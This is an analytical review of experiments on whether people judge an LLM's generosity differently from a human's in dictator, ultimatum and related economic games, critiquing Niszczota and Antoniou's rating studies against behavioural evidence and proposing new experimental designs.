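The LLM-responder version is a better test of whether raters were protecting the user's money. An LLM that rejects an $8 offer on its user's behalf loses the user $8, which seems a clearer betrayal than offering too much. Raters gave the LLM's rejection -0.54, practically the same as the -0.56 they gave a human who rejected $8 for himself, though the scale left plenty of room to rate the LLM lower.

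Other research suggests that people do notice who is behind a machine. In *ultimatum bargaining algorithms vs humans* (*Economics Letters*, 2024), players mostly treated human and algorithmic opponents alike, but they were more willing to forgo money when the algorithm's earnings went to a human. This may show consideration for that human, but not necessarily, because a player can forgo money either by offering more than necessary, which helps the person behind the algorithm, or by rejecting an offer, which leaves that person with nothing.

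It's also possible that raters cared about the user but misjudged what a rejection would do. When a customer hands back excess change, the shop recovers its money. Someone used to this may approve of refusing the $8 in the ultimatum game without noticing that the refusal means nobody gets the money.

Alternatively, raters may not have objected to the LLM's generosity at all. When a person offers a stranger $8 out of $10, refusing is rude as well as wasteful. Refusing the same offer from an LLM is less rude because there is less kindness to reject. This would produce a gap between human and LLM offers when the offers are high, but not when they are very low, since a very low offer isn't kind in either case.

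The offer of $4 fits this reading slightly better than Niszczota and Antoniou's. It leaves the user with $6, so it can't be unfair to him, but rejecting it still scored 0.08 higher when the offer came from an LLM. That gap is weak evidence because it is not quite significant after the correction (p = .093). The LLM's ratings are also closer to the middle of the scale for both the lowest and the highest offers, which may be unrelated to generosity.

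### Do people suspect a catch?

People sometimes refuse a generous offer because they think something must be wrong with it. If generosity seemed more suspicious from an LLM than from a person, that alone could make refusing the LLM's offer more acceptable.

In *Too good to be true*, Lebrun, Vonasch and Bartneck (2024) had a person or a robot offer people either a cookie or a cookie with $2. Adding the money made people less likely to accept, whether the offer came from the person or the robot. The researchers use the term "phantom costs" for the drawbacks people imagine in such offers, such as the cookie being poisoned. Robots could evidently arouse this suspicion too, but overall people accepted offers from robots more often than offers from people.

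In *People Perceive More Phantom Costs From Autonomous Agents*, the same group (Lebrun, Bartneck and colleagues, 2025) then compared a human and a robot making a much larger giveaway. They asked 855 Americans to imagine a salesman or a sales robot offering them a used car worth about $30,000 for either $29,900 or $5,000. The lower price made people suspicious of both sellers, but they agreed more strongly that the human had a hidden agenda, by 1.1 points on a seven-point scale. The odds that they would buy the $5,000 car were 2.25 times as high when the robot was selling it.

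Lebrun and colleagues think the robot aroused less suspicion than the salesman because people don't expect a robot to look out for itself. Participants rated the salesman's self-interest at 5.28 out of 7 and the robot's at 2.77. In another comparison, sellers who set their own prices aroused more suspicion than sellers who needed a manager's approval. An LLM that decides on an offer by itself is more like the sellers who set their own prices. But this independence increased suspicion of human sellers too, so it doesn't make people suspect the robot more than the salesman.

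If suspicion worked the same way in the ultimatum game, raters would have been more forgiving of someone who refused $8 from a human, but they were more forgiving when it came from an LLM. There is also less to be suspicious about in the game, because the rules fix what each player receives if the responder accepts, whereas a car can have a hidden fault. A robot that sells cars for a dealer is not much like an LLM that divides money for a private person, and Lebrun and colleagues asked people what they would do themselves, not what others would approve of. Still, suspicion looks like a poor explanation for the ratings.

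### Each half of the claim fails in the other game

The lower limit on an AI's generosity appears only in the dictator game, and the upper limit only in the ultimatum game. Raters did not find it more appropriate to reject the LLM's low offers in the ultimatum game, and its gifts of £8 to £10 drew no significant penalty in the dictator game. If people thought that an AI should be neither ungenerous nor too generous, we might expect both limits in both games.

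The missing penalty for high gifts is the more serious problem for Niszczota and Antoniou's conclusion. If people object to an AI giving away its user's money, that should be easiest to see in the dictator game, where the LLM alone decides the outcome and raters judge the gift directly.

One possible defence is that people do object to excessive generosity, but only when they can see who is paying for it. The dictator game credited the money to the LLM, whereas in the ultimatum game the table that raters filled in showed Participant A getting whatever the LLM didn't give away. A British rater in the dictator game who saw an LLM give away £10 and end up with £0 may have thought that nobody had lost anything, while an American rater in the ultimatum game could see that a person had lost money.

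That would preserve the upper limit but weaken the lower one. If British raters thought the money belonged to the LLM, they were giving low ratings to an LLM that kept money for itself, and we can't assume they would be as hard on one that kept it for its user. The two limits would then apply to different situations. They already come from people in different countries who were asked different questions, one about making a gift and the other about refusing an offer, so we can't tell which of these differences explains the mismatch.

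Niszczota and Antoniou also say that their result for high offers agrees with earlier findings that people consider it inappropriate to offer more than half. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov's raters, however, considered offers above half more appropriate than offers below half, though they disagreed a lot about high offers. They rated the equal split most appropriate in both the dictator and the ultimatum game. Krupka and Weber's average ratings for high gifts were also all above zero. People seem to consider giving too much a smaller fault than giving too little, and many don't consider it a fault.

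In the dictator game, approval does peak at offers that are "neither ungenerous nor too generous", but this is as true for human allocators as for LLMs. There is fairly good evidence that people hold AI to a different standard from humans at the lower limit of generosity when the LLM alone decides. For the upper limit, the only evidence is that people disapprove somewhat less of refusing a generous offer from an LLM than one from a human.

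That is too little evidence to show that people want an AI to give less than a human would, or how much giving is too much. A better test would have people rate the LLM's offers directly, tell them that the user gets whatever is left, and include a human delegate for comparison.

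## Are people judging generosity, or something else about the AI?

The British raters gave an LLM lower marks than a human both for keeping most of the £10 and for splitting it equally, which suggests they were judging more than generosity. Some may have misunderstood whose money the LLM was keeping, and others may have disliked the use of a machine however much it gave.

### Whose £10 was it?

Niszczota and Antoniou print their full instructions in a supplement. In the ordinary version of the dictator game, they told raters that Participant A could give away any of "his or her £10" and keep the rest "for him or herself". In the LLM version, they told raters that Participant A had delegated a task to an LLM, then did not mention Participant A again. Raters read that in each pair "the LLM will receive £10" and could give money to Participant B or keep it. They also read that the researchers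 would pay "the LLM and Participant B" according to the LLM's choice, plus a small participation fee for each. In the table that raters filled in, the row for giving nothing reads "LLM A gets £10, Participant B gets £0".

A rater could work out that the LLM was standing in for Participant A, who would collect the money. But a rater who took the words literally would have pictured a computer program keeping £10 for itself, and nothing in the instructions rules that out. When planning the study, Niszczota and Antoniou wrote that a low offer might outrage people whether they thought the LLM worked on its "own" behalf or on behalf of a human. They called the human case more plausible, but their table describes the LLM as working on its own behalf.

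The American experiment was clearer. Its instructions still described the LLM as receiving the $10, but every row of the table named Participant A as the person who would get the rest. Unlike the British raters, the American raters also read a short explanation of what an LLM is, with ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude as examples.

Many British raters failed an attention check that asked them to identify Participant A, "the decision-maker", probably also because they were confused about who was who. Niszczota and Antoniou attribute the failures to the question's ambiguity and don't report how many raters failed, but we can make a rough estimate. When they applied both checks, the interval around the difference between low and high splits became about 15% wider. The width of an interval is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so if both groups lost the same share of raters,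 applying both checks removed about a quarter of them. If the failures were all in the LLM version, where the question was hard to answer, about 40% of that group failed.

The LLM's overall rating is still lower under the stricter rule (z = -8.53, compared with -10.37 before), which suggests that careless raters don't explain the difference. But the check asked only who made the decision, not who raters thought was getting the money. If the researchers counted "LLM" as the correct answer in the LLM version, the stricter rule may even have favored raters who misunderstood this. Those who passed would have thought of Participant A as a machine, so they would have been especially likely to think that the machine kept A's share.

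### Who ends up with the money

Von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023) showed in *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* that when a player is a machine, people's behaviour depends heavily on the beneficiary, meaning whoever ends up with the money credited to that player. They reviewed 160 experiments in which people played games with machines and found that 132 of them gave participants no information about what happened to the machine's money. They then ran an experiment with 1,198 Americans to see how much this mattered.

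Of these participants, 899 each chose 30 times between two ways of dividing money with a partner, one of which was better for the person choosing. Some played the dictator game, and others played a related game in which the partner moved first. The partner was either a human or a machine, and the researchers varied what they told people about the machine's share.

| Partner | Who received the partner's money | Generous choices |
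|---|---|---|
| Human | The partner | 29.9% |
| Machine | Another participant | 24.3% |
| Machine | The machine's programmer | 23.5% |
| Machine | No information | 14.5% |
| Machine | The machine | 13.4% |
| Machine | Nobody | 9.4% |

People were less than half as generous to a machine that kept its money as to a human. Telling them that a human would receive the machine's money closed about two thirds of that gap. They still shared a little less than they did with a human directly, so the machine's presence seems to have made some difference of its own.

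People who were told nothing about the beneficiary behaved much like those who were told that the machine kept the money. Afterwards, 42% of them wrote that nobody received it. When von Schenk and colleagues showed the same instructions to 150 people who weren't playing, only 18% thought so. The players apparently preferred a belief that made it easier to be selfish. Niszczota and Antoniou's raters had no such motive, which makes them more like the 150 readers. But those readers also made different assumptions about who got the money, and 21% thought that the experimenter kept it.

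These participants were giving money to a machine, while the British raters were judging a machine that gave money to a person. Still, people seem to attach little value to a machine's share when no human gets it. A rater who saw a stranger get £2 would therefore probably judge the split more harshly if she pictured the LLM keeping the other £8, which would then benefit nobody, than if she pictured the £8 going to the user.

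The beneficiary also mattered in the ultimatum game mentioned earlier (Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues, 2024, *Ultimatum bargaining*). Players gave up more money when a human received the algorithm's earnings, but it made no difference whether the algorithm imitated people, maximised its own gains or came with no explanation.

*Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) reports a more mixed result. In its experiment, 78 people in Osaka bargained over 100 points with another person or with the LLM GPT-5.4. The players took turns making offers for up to three stages, and each delay made the points worth less. People accepted 86.0% of the AI's offers of less than half when its points were worth nothing to anyone, and 97.6% when its points could affect another participant's pay. But the possible effect on someone's pay didn't make their own offers more generous. They offered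 the AI 38.3 points on average when its points could affect another participant's pay and 38.2 when they couldn't, compared with 41.7 to a human opponent.

People should have found it easier to be generous when a human benefited, because their own points counted towards their pay only half the time. Fu and colleagues suggest that the first mover's strong bargaining position left little room for fairness to show. Participants may also have failed to infer that their opponent's points might go to someone else, since the researchers told them only that their own pay might depend on an AI's earnings.

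The rise in acceptance is also based on few decisions. People rejected 18 of 129 low offers when there was no beneficiary and 3 of 126 when there was one. Each group had only 26 people making repeated decisions, so a few who kept rejecting low offers could account for much of the difference. But von Schenk and colleagues' larger experiment shows that the wording of the British study could have affected its results.

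### Dislike of letting a machine decide

If raters simply dislike a machine making this kind of decision, the LLM should lose about the same amount of approval at every split. In the British ratings, it roughly does. Subtracting 0.11 from each of the human's eleven ratings gives the LLM's rating to within 0.10 at every gift except £10. This explanation also fits the LLM's lower rating at the equal split, because raters would dislike a machine making even a fair decision. It fails at £10, where the LLM's rating was 0.07 higher than the human's.

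Separate evidence suggests that people dislike dealing with machines over money. In *For What It's Worth* (Erlei, Das and colleagues, 2022), responders in an ultimatum game chose whether to bargain with a human, a human with an AI adviser, or an AI system acting for a human. Most chose the human, and many were willing to pay to do so.

The American experiment is evidence against a general dislike of machines making decisions. In one version, an LLM answered offers on its user's behalf, and raters judged its decisions directly, as the British raters did. Averaged over all eleven offers, they rated the LLM only 0.02 below a human, with a margin of error of about 0.05. A dislike as strong as the one in the British ratings would have shown up. To fit both results, people would have to mind a machine proposing a division but not a machine refusing one. That could be true, and it is close to what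 Niszczota and Antoniou conclude, but it is much more specific than a general dislike.

Niszczota and Antoniou could test this explanation with data they already have. At the end of the American experiment, they asked raters whether it was appropriate for an LLM (or a human) to make these decisions, but their table of background answers omits this question. If the people who answered "No" were the ones who gave the LLM low marks at every offer, that would support the explanation.

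### A machine has no use for money

Most people don't think machines need money. In a survey of 299 people that von Schenk and colleagues cite, agreement that machines need or desire money averaged 26 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 83 for humans. A British rater who shared this view and thought the LLM was keeping the £10 should have disliked the low splits and approved of giving everything away. She should also have disliked the equal split, because it leaves the LLM with £5 it can't use.

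This would explain why the LLM lost so much approval at £5 and why nearly twice as many raters gave the £10 gift their highest rating when an LLM made it. But only a minority of raters can have thought this way, because otherwise the best-rated gift would have moved from £5 to £10.

Suppose that a minority of one rater in ten gave the lowest mark to every gift below £10 and the highest mark to the £10 gift, while everyone else judged the LLM as they would a human. The average rating would fall by 0.18 at £5 and rise by 0.09 at £10. These figures are close to the actual changes, which were a fall of 0.20 and a rise of 0.07.

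A minority of raters who thought the machine should hand over everything could explain the middle and the very top of the British table, but most of the drop at the low splits must have another cause. At £2, the human's rating is already -0.42, so a tenth of raters would lower the average by only 0.06, while the actual drop was 0.17.

The American results are at least compatible with this explanation. Those raters read in the table that a person would get whatever the LLM held back, so they had no reason to think the money was wasted on a machine. They were no more willing to see low offers rejected when the LLM made them.

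### Hiding behind the machine

People may also suspect that the user is using the LLM to deflect blame for an unfavourable offer. Niszczota and Antoniou raise this possibility, writing that people use machines for this purpose. The suspicion is plausible, since delegating to AI can encourage generosity in some conditions and dishonesty in others, according to *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), a review of research on how people and AI systems interact.

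Suspicion that a person is hiding behind the LLM doesn't seem to explain the lower ratings. A suspicious rater would mark the LLM down for keeping £8 but not for splitting the money equally, because nobody needs to hide a fair decision. Yet the equal split lost about as much approval as the low offers. A suspicious rater should also find it more acceptable to reject a low offer in the ultimatum game when it comes from an LLM, since that would punish the person hiding behind it. The American raters found it slightly less acceptable to reject offers of $0 to $2 from an LLM, though the difference wasn't significant.

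The user also had little blame to avoid, because Participants A and B were anonymous to each other in every version. A person who kept all £10 herself was as safe from blame as one who let an LLM do it.

That makes suspicion the weakest of these explanations, although the British experiment wasn't a proper test of it. Niszczota and Antoniou told raters that a choice was inappropriate if someone might be angry at the LLM for making it. A rater who blamed the user had no way to record that, and might even have rated the LLM more leniently because she thought the user was responsible. The ratings therefore only weakly support the researchers' advice that people can't simply shift the blame onto machines. To find out whom raters blame, someone would have to ask them whom they would be angry with.

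### Not knowing what the norm is

People have a fairly clear idea of how someone with £10 should treat a stranger, but they may be less sure, or agree less with each other, when an LLM is involved. If more people then answer almost at random, or their answers cancel out, positive and negative averages both move towards zero.

This happened in the American experiment when an LLM made the offers. Shrinking each of the human proposer's eleven ratings by a fifth gives the LLM proposer's ratings to within 0.08, and to within 0.06 at every offer except $4. For example, rejecting $0 from a human scored 0.48, which shrinks to 0.38, and rejecting $0 from the LLM scored 0.39. Rejecting $8 from a human scored -0.56, which shrinks to -0.45, and rejecting it from the LLM scored -0.41. Sampling error alone could produce differences of this size, since the 95% intervals extend about 0.08 on either side.

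Niszczota and Antoniou took the change at the high offers as a sign that the LLM had been too generous. But ratings of the high offers were also further from zero than most ratings of the low offers, so they had more room to move towards it. Uncertainty could therefore produce the same result even if nobody minded the LLM's generosity.

Disagreement or confusion among raters fits the ratings better than caution does. The confidence intervals for offers of $6 to $10 are slightly wider when an LLM proposes than when an LLM responds, which suggests that answers were, if anything, more spread out. If individual raters had cautiously chosen the two middle answers, their answers would have become more alike.

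Uncertainty can't explain the ratings of low splits in the British experiment. A human who gave nothing scored -0.75, and uncertainty would have moved the LLM's rating closer to zero. Instead, the LLM scored -0.85, and it was also rated further below zero than the human for giving £1, £2 and £3. Uncertainty could explain the ratings from £5 to £9, where the LLM's rating is about three quarters of the human's at each amount.

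The extra disapproval of an LLM that kept most of the money therefore looks like a real judgement, and any uncertainty among raters would have made it look smaller. We don't know whether they objected to a machine making the decision, to a machine keeping money it couldn't use, or to both. Uncertainty about the norm explains why an LLM might seem too generous at least as well as concern for the user does, and it requires fewer assumptions about what raters were thinking.

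### An experiment that could separate the explanations

A new experiment could have raters directly judge each gift in a dictator game. Every row would state who gets the rest of the money, and each rater would see one of five versions.

| Version | Who decides | Who gets the rest |
|---|---|---|
| A | The user | The user |
| B | A human delegate whom the user chose | The user |
| C | An LLM that the user chose | The user |
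| D | An LLM that the researchers assigned to the user | The user |
| E | An LLM that the researchers assigned | Nobody |

Comparing A with B would show what people think of delegation in general, which neither existing experiment can show. If people dislike machines making these decisions, C should score below B at every split. If they suspect the user of hiding behind the LLM, C should score below D, because a user who had no say can't be hiding, but only when the LLM keeps most of the money. If they think money is wasted on a machine, E should score below D at the low and equal splits and above it when the LLM gives everything away. Von Schenk and colleagues' instructions would be a good model for describing the beneficiary.

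The researchers could measure uncertainty by asking raters how sure they are that most people gave the same answer. If uncertainty explains the American results, raters should be less sure about the LLM than about the human, and the averages should be closest to zero where raters are least sure. It would also help to ask some raters for their personal opinion without a bonus for matching, since Huffman and colleagues found that this made differences between allocators easier to see.

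The attention check should ask who gets the money that the decision-maker doesn't give away.

None of this would need an unusually large sample. British raters' answers for gifts up to £5 had a standard deviation of about 0.5. A study with about 400 raters per version would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.10 for any one of those gifts, before correcting for multiple tests. Five versions would need about 2,000 people, fewer than Niszczota and Antoniou recruited for their two experiments. Testing whether a gap varies between gifts would need more people.

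### Ten pounds, one meeting, two countries

Even a perfect version of this experiment would involve a small sum that nobody had earned. Niszczota and Antoniou note that people consider a recipient less deserving when the allocator had to work for the money. An AI agent will mostly handle money that its user earned, so an equal split may often not be the norm. The ratings also don't show whether people would mind an LLM keeping £8,000 of £10,000 for its user as much as they mind it keeping £8 of £10. They might judge it more harshly because the other person loses more, or less harshly because protecting a large sum seems like part of its job.

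The players in these games also meet only once. An agent that splits household bills would deal with the same flatmates every month, and they could get used to it or retaliate. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* describes a "machine penalty" that experiments repeatedly find, in which people cooperate less with a partner they know is artificial. But the penalty doesn't appear in every setting. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 126 people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate than if they betray each other. The participants could chat with their partner, the LLM GPT-5.2, and at first they cooperated with it about as much as people do with each other.

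Behaviour can also change with practice. Fu and colleagues' participants lowered their opening offers over ten rounds, and by the later rounds they accepted nearly all of the AI's low offers. Niszczota and Antoniou's ratings measure only what people think of a single decision between strangers.

All of their raters lived in the UK or the US, which the researchers list as a limitation because attitudes to AI differ between countries. People elsewhere may also treat humans and machines differently. Fu and colleagues' participants in Osaka, for example, offered more to a human than to an AI. But that experiment measured what people did with their own money, so it doesn't show whether people in Japan would consider an LLM's low offer less appropriate than a human's.

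Opinions within the two countries may also depend on people's experience with AI. Niszczota and Antoniou asked raters how often they used AI and how much they trusted it, but left those answers out of their regressions. If most of the disapproval came from the 45% of the British sample who rarely or never used AI, the disapproval could fade as more of them start using it.

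## Do recipients treat AI offers the way these ratings suggest?

Unlike a responder, who loses $8 by rejecting an $8 offer, a rater can approve of a rejection without losing money. Niszczota and Antoniou still want their ratings to help explain behavior, and propose that people treat machines differently in economic games partly because they apply different norms to machines. If so, responders should reject an LLM's low offers about as often as a person's and its high offers slightly more often, since the American raters' judgments of rejections followed that pattern.

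### Low offers from a computer

Researchers compared human and computer proposers long before LLMs existed. In *The Neural Basis of Economic Decision-Making in the Ultimatum Game*, Sanfey and colleagues (2003) scanned the brains of 19 people while they responded to offers to split $10. Each participant first met ten people introduced as partners, then played one round with each and ten rounds with a computer. The researchers had in fact scripted the human offers too, so both sets contained five equal splits, one offer of $3, two of $2 and two of $1.

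Participants accepted every equal split. They rejected about 47% of the $2 offers from people and, judging by the published test statistics, 16% of those from the computer. For the $1 offers, the rates were about 61% for people and 34% for the computer.

Sanfey and colleagues attributed the difference to emotion. The anterior insula, a brain region associated with pain, anger and disgust, was more active when low offers came from people than when they came from the computer. Participants with more activity there also rejected more of the low human offers. On this account, people take a low offer from another person as an insult and give up money to punish it, but a computer can't insult them because it has no intentions.

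People turned down a third of the computer's $1 offers, so insult can't be the whole reason for rejecting an offer. As *Social Influences on Inequity Aversion in Children* points out, no human would have received the better share if these offers had been accepted. Some people may dislike getting less, whoever is responsible.

Later experiments only partly support this. In *Money talks* (2014), players rejected 34% of offers from people and 18% from computers, counting fair and unfair offers together. But in *Agency matters! Social preferences in the three-person ultimatum game* (2013), which added a third player with no say in the outcome, responders accepted human and computer offers at almost the same rate (52% and 53%).

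### ChatGPT playing for a paid participant

In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) studied a situation closer to that of an AI agent acting for a user. In their main experiment, 2,905 people from a British online sample played five games in pairs. In each pair, an early version of ChatGPT could decide for one of the players, who received the earnings from its decision.

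The researchers varied how ChatGPT got involved. In the first arrangement, it took over at random half the time. In the second, the player could delegate to it openly, and in the third, the player could delegate in secret. In the first two, the other player answered every question twice, once in case a human had decided and once in case ChatGPT had, so the researchers could compare how 1,936 people treated each kind of partner.

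The games include the ultimatum game and the prisoner's dilemma. In the trust game, one player can send 2 units to the other, the researchers triple them, and the second player decides how much to return. In the stag hunt, both players do best if both cooperate, but a player who cooperates alone does worst. In the coordination game, each player picks one of five planets, and both earn more if their choices match.

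| Decision | Human partner | ChatGPT deciding for a human |
|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum game: offer, out of 10 | 4.81 | 4.53 |
| Ultimatum game: minimum acceptable offer | 4.12 | 4.17 |
| Trust game: sent the money | 74% | 62% |
| Trust game: amount returned, out of 6 | 2.55 | 2.35 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperated | 56% | 49% |
| Stag hunt: cooperated | 76% | 70% |
| Coordination game: chose the most common option | 69% | 60% |

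The minimum acceptable offer is the best test of the American ratings, and it barely changed. The gap was 0.05 units, the same as if five people in every hundred had raised their minimum by one unit. This gap is statistically significant (p = .027), but even a trivial difference can be significant when nearly 2,000 people each answer both questions.

Niszczota and Antoniou cite this result as one reason they expected outrage at low offers from machines. It fits better with the American ratings of low offers, because in both experiments people treated a stingy LLM about as they would a stingy person.

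Dvorak and colleagues couldn't test reactions to high offers, because they asked only for a minimum.

The difference in offers is more than five times as large. People offered 0.28 units less when ChatGPT was going to respond, although a person would receive the money. They may have cared less about fairness, or just expected ChatGPT to accept less than a human would, which it did. The amount returned in the trust game is a better measure of generosity because the partner can't reject it. It fell by 8% when ChatGPT had made the decision to trust. Participants also reported caring less about equality when an AI decided for the other person (2.99 on a scale from 0 to 4) than when a human decided (3.26).

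So people treated the AI's side worse even though a human was the beneficiary. The user received smaller offers and less trust than if they had made the decisions themselves.

### Delegating openly and in secret

People might have been punishing their partners for choosing to delegate. Dvorak and colleagues combined each player's decisions into an index of how much they contributed to payoffs. When ChatGPT took over at random, the index was 0.65 for decisions aimed at ChatGPT and 0.69 for those aimed at humans. When partners could choose whether to delegate, the gap doubled, with an index of 0.63 for ChatGPT and 0.71 for humans.

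Part of that wider gap came from better treatment of partners who had kept the decision. The researchers also planned a direct test of whether people were less generous towards a partner who had chosen to delegate than towards one whose decision ChatGPT took over at random. The difference was small and not significant (0.53 against 0.55 on an index of prosocial choices), which is further evidence against the idea that people react badly to LLMs because they suspect the user of hiding behind them.

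In the same experiment, participants' ratings didn't fully match their behavior. They rated open delegation as mildly appropriate on average (2.48 on a scale from 0 to 4), but gave less to partners who delegated openly.

The adverse reaction disappeared when people didn't know whether ChatGPT had decided. When delegation was secret, the payoff index was 0.71, no lower than for decisions toward a known human. People behaved as though they were dealing with a person, even though they expected others to delegate. When 647 other people tried to tell ChatGPT's decisions from human ones, they did no better than guessing in most of the games, unless they also saw the written reasons.

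Users delegated slightly more often when they could do so secretly (41% of decisions, compared with 38%), perhaps because they expected a worse reaction if they delegated openly.

Other players treated ChatGPT about the same when it was personalised to its user as when it wasn't (0.66 against 0.65 on the payoff index). To personalise it, the researchers asked some participants seven questions before the game, such as whether they preferred fairness or efficiency, and selfishness or altruism. They then instructed ChatGPT to act like a person with those preferences. Other players thought the personalised version's decisions matched the user's somewhat better, but their average answer was still just below the middle of the scale. People may therefore see an LLM's offer as the machine's own choice even when they know the user has influenced it.

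Dvorak and colleagues gave players no feedback between games, so nobody could learn how ChatGPT behaved. They caution that reactions may change in repeated play.

### A repeated game with the opposite result

In *Inequity Aversion Toward AI Counterparts* (Borthakur, Diep and Plaks, 2025), participants played 21 rounds of the ultimatum game with an AI or a human and received fair, low and high offers. They rejected low offers more often when the AI made them, and high offers more often when the human did.

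Participants also reported feeling worse after low offers from the AI than after ones from a human. The researchers measured heart rate variability, the variation in time between heartbeats, which psychologists use as a sign of how well people regulate their emotions. It was more strongly related to rejecting low offers when they came from the AI than when they came from a human. Borthakur and colleagues propose that self-regulation plays an important part in how people respond to AI behaviour.

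These results contradict Sanfey's for low offers and the American ratings for high offers. The table also includes the bargaining experiment in Osaka, where people accepted 85.3% of low opening offers from a human and about the same share from an AI whose earnings went to nobody.

| Source | What people did | Low offers from a machine, compared with a human's | High offers from a machine, compared with a human's |
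|---|---|---|---|
| Sanfey and colleagues | Accepted or rejected | Rejected less | Not tested |
| Dvorak and colleagues | Named a minimum | Minimum 0.05 units higher | Not measurable |
| Borthakur and colleagues | Accepted or rejected over 21 rounds | Rejected more | Rejected less |
| Fu and colleagues | Accepted or rejected over 10 rounds | About the same | Too few to compare |
| Niszczota and Antoniou | Rated rejections | No significant difference | Rejection more acceptable |

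Niszczota and Antoniou group Borthakur's experiment with Sanfey's as work on "unsophisticated" machines, and suggest that modern AI provokes emotional reactions that older machines didn't. But the two experiments found opposite results for low offers, so the machines' lack of sophistication can't explain both. Borthakur's participants reacted more emotionally to a low offer from an AI than to one from a human, which is closer to the reaction Niszczota and Antoniou attribute to modern AI.

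Only one experiment in the table recorded what people did with high offers, and its result was the opposite of what the ratings suggest. So the table contains no behavioural evidence that people reject an AI's offer because it is too generous.

### When the recipient can't refuse

The British ratings are harder to compare with behaviour because the recipient in a dictator game makes no decision. One option is to observe what recipients do afterwards. *AI-induced indifference* reports four experiments with 2,425 people in total. In the first, people who had received an unfair allocation of money from an AI were less willing than those who had received one from a human to pay to punish an unfair person in a later, unrelated decision. Further experiments suggested that this was because people blamed the AI less than a human for the unfairness, which reduced their wish to punish injustice.

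This doesn't necessarily conflict with the British raters' harsher judgments of low gifts from an LLM than from a human, because people can consider a decision inappropriate without blaming the machine that made it. Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that recipients might retaliate against the AI in later dealings, but low ratings don't show that they will.

### Approving of a rejection and making one

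Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that their results differ from Borthakur's because they measured norms instead of behaviour and described a single round instead of many.

The difference between norms and behaviour matters most for high offers, because rejecting them means giving up more money. Krupka and Weber's estimates imply that people value each point of approval on the rating scale at $2.83. At that rate, the raters' extra 0.15 points of approval for rejecting $8 from an LLM are worth about 42 cents, while rejecting the offer costs $8. The $2.83 value comes from a different game, but it would have to be many times larger for the ratings to lead to many more rejections.

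This explains why the raters' view might not show up in behaviour, but not why people rejected high offers from a human more often than from an AI. Guilt might explain that difference. Someone who accepts $8 of a stranger's $10 leaves the stranger with $2 and may feel bad about it. She has less reason to feel bad about taking the same amount from a machine.

A rater may instead be thinking about manners, since refusing a generous offer may seem ruder when it comes from a person than from an LLM. That would make raters less likely to approve of refusing the human's offer, even though guilt makes players more likely to refuse it. Both responses could be sensible. To check this, researchers would need to have the same people rate rejections and decide on offers for real money.

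### Does it matter how many rounds they play?

A responder who will play again has an extra reason to reject a low offer. If the proposer might learn, rejecting $2 now could lead to better offers later. People may even reject low offers for other people's benefit. In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool had people play an ultimatum game in which their responses trained an AI, and found that they gave up money to make it fairer.

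That could explain why Borthakur's participants rejected more low offers from the AI, if they thought it was more likely than a human to learn from being rejected. But it doesn't fit Sanfey's experiment, where people played ten rounds with the computer and only one with each human. If they had wanted to teach the other side, they should have rejected more of the computer's offers, but they rejected fewer. Perhaps people in 2003 didn't expect a computer to learn from rejection, whereas people today expect an AI to do so.

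In Osaka, ten rounds of play didn't make people harsher towards the AI than towards humans, so repetition doesn't reliably have that effect. Repetition also gives people no obvious reason to reject a human's high offers more often than an AI's.

### Does the AI act for anyone?

The experiments also differ in who gains or loses from the machine's offer, which could explain the conflict over high offers better than the number of rounds does. Borthakur and colleagues describe their AI as a counterpart, not as someone's delegate, so participants may have thought it was playing for itself and that accepting a generous offer would cost nobody anything. The American raters knew that a person was paying for the LLM's generosity. People may be less comfortable accepting a generous offer from a machine when the money comes from someone else.

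The evidence on low offers is less consistent. Sanfey's participants rejected fewer low offers from a computer that acted for nobody than from humans. In Osaka, however, giving the AI a beneficiary made people reject fewer of its low offers. Players in Dvorak and colleagues' experiment knew that a person would receive ChatGPT's earnings, and they set almost the same minimum acceptable offer for it as for a human. Having a beneficiary clearly matters in some settings, but it doesn't predict all of these results.

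An experiment could settle the question about high offers by having an LLM make real offers of $8 to responders. For some responders, a user would get the remaining $2, and for others nobody would. If people object to an AI giving away its user's money, they should reject the offer more often when there is a user. But people who object might still accept, because rejecting the offer would cost the user the remaining $2. None of the experiments above made this comparison.

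### An AI that cooperates too readily

*Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) looked at how people treat AI partners with different characters, rather than how they respond to particular offers, as in the experiments described so far. In the study, 1,152 students in three Chinese cities played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with a new partner each round. Before choosing, each player sent two messages, which often led to a non-binding promise to cooperate.

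The partner was another student or an agent based on GPT-4. The researchers gave each agent one of three characters. The cooperative agent aimed to help the human, the selfish agent pursued only its own payoff, and the fair agent balanced its own interest against the common interest, with slightly more weight on its own.

Students who knew they were playing with a machine cooperated with the fair agent about as much as other students did with each other. They cooperated about half a standard deviation less with the cooperative agent and about one standard deviation less with the selfish one. The same pattern appeared when the researchers told students only that their partner could be a machine or a human.

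Wang and colleagues say that the fair agent overcame the "machine penalty", but with 144 students in each condition, their study could have missed a modest one. The estimated difference from human partners was 0.11 standard deviations, and the true difference could be as large as about a third of a standard deviation.

The cooperative agent consistently kept its promises, and students rated it as more trustworthy and likeable than a human partner, but they took advantage of it more often than they did of the fair agent. When the researchers paid students to guess how often others had cooperated with it, the guesses fell into two groups, which the researchers interpreted as a split between people who would return its kindness and people who would exploit it.

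Students who had played with the fair agent guessed higher levels of cooperation by others than students who had played with humans, although both groups actually cooperated about equally. Here too, people believed that others treated an AI better than people actually did.

The fair agent sometimes broke its promises, mostly to avoid being exploited or ending up with less than its partner. Wang and colleagues argue that this made it more effective, since people respect a partner who will cooperate but won't tolerate being cheated. Among the three agents, people cooperated most with the one that broke promises occasionally. But the researchers didn't vary promise-breaking separately from the agent's character, and each agent's messages and choices also depended on what the student wrote to it. The broken promises may have had little to do with the fair agent's success.

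This is weak evidence that an AI delegate can be too generous. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players who cooperate earn the same amount, so the cooperative agent wasn't offering its partner more than half. It also played for itself, so no user lost money when a student betrayed it. Students might have betrayed it less often if a person would have lost money, though Dvorak and colleagues' participants still cooperated less with ChatGPT than with a human when ChatGPT was playing for someone.

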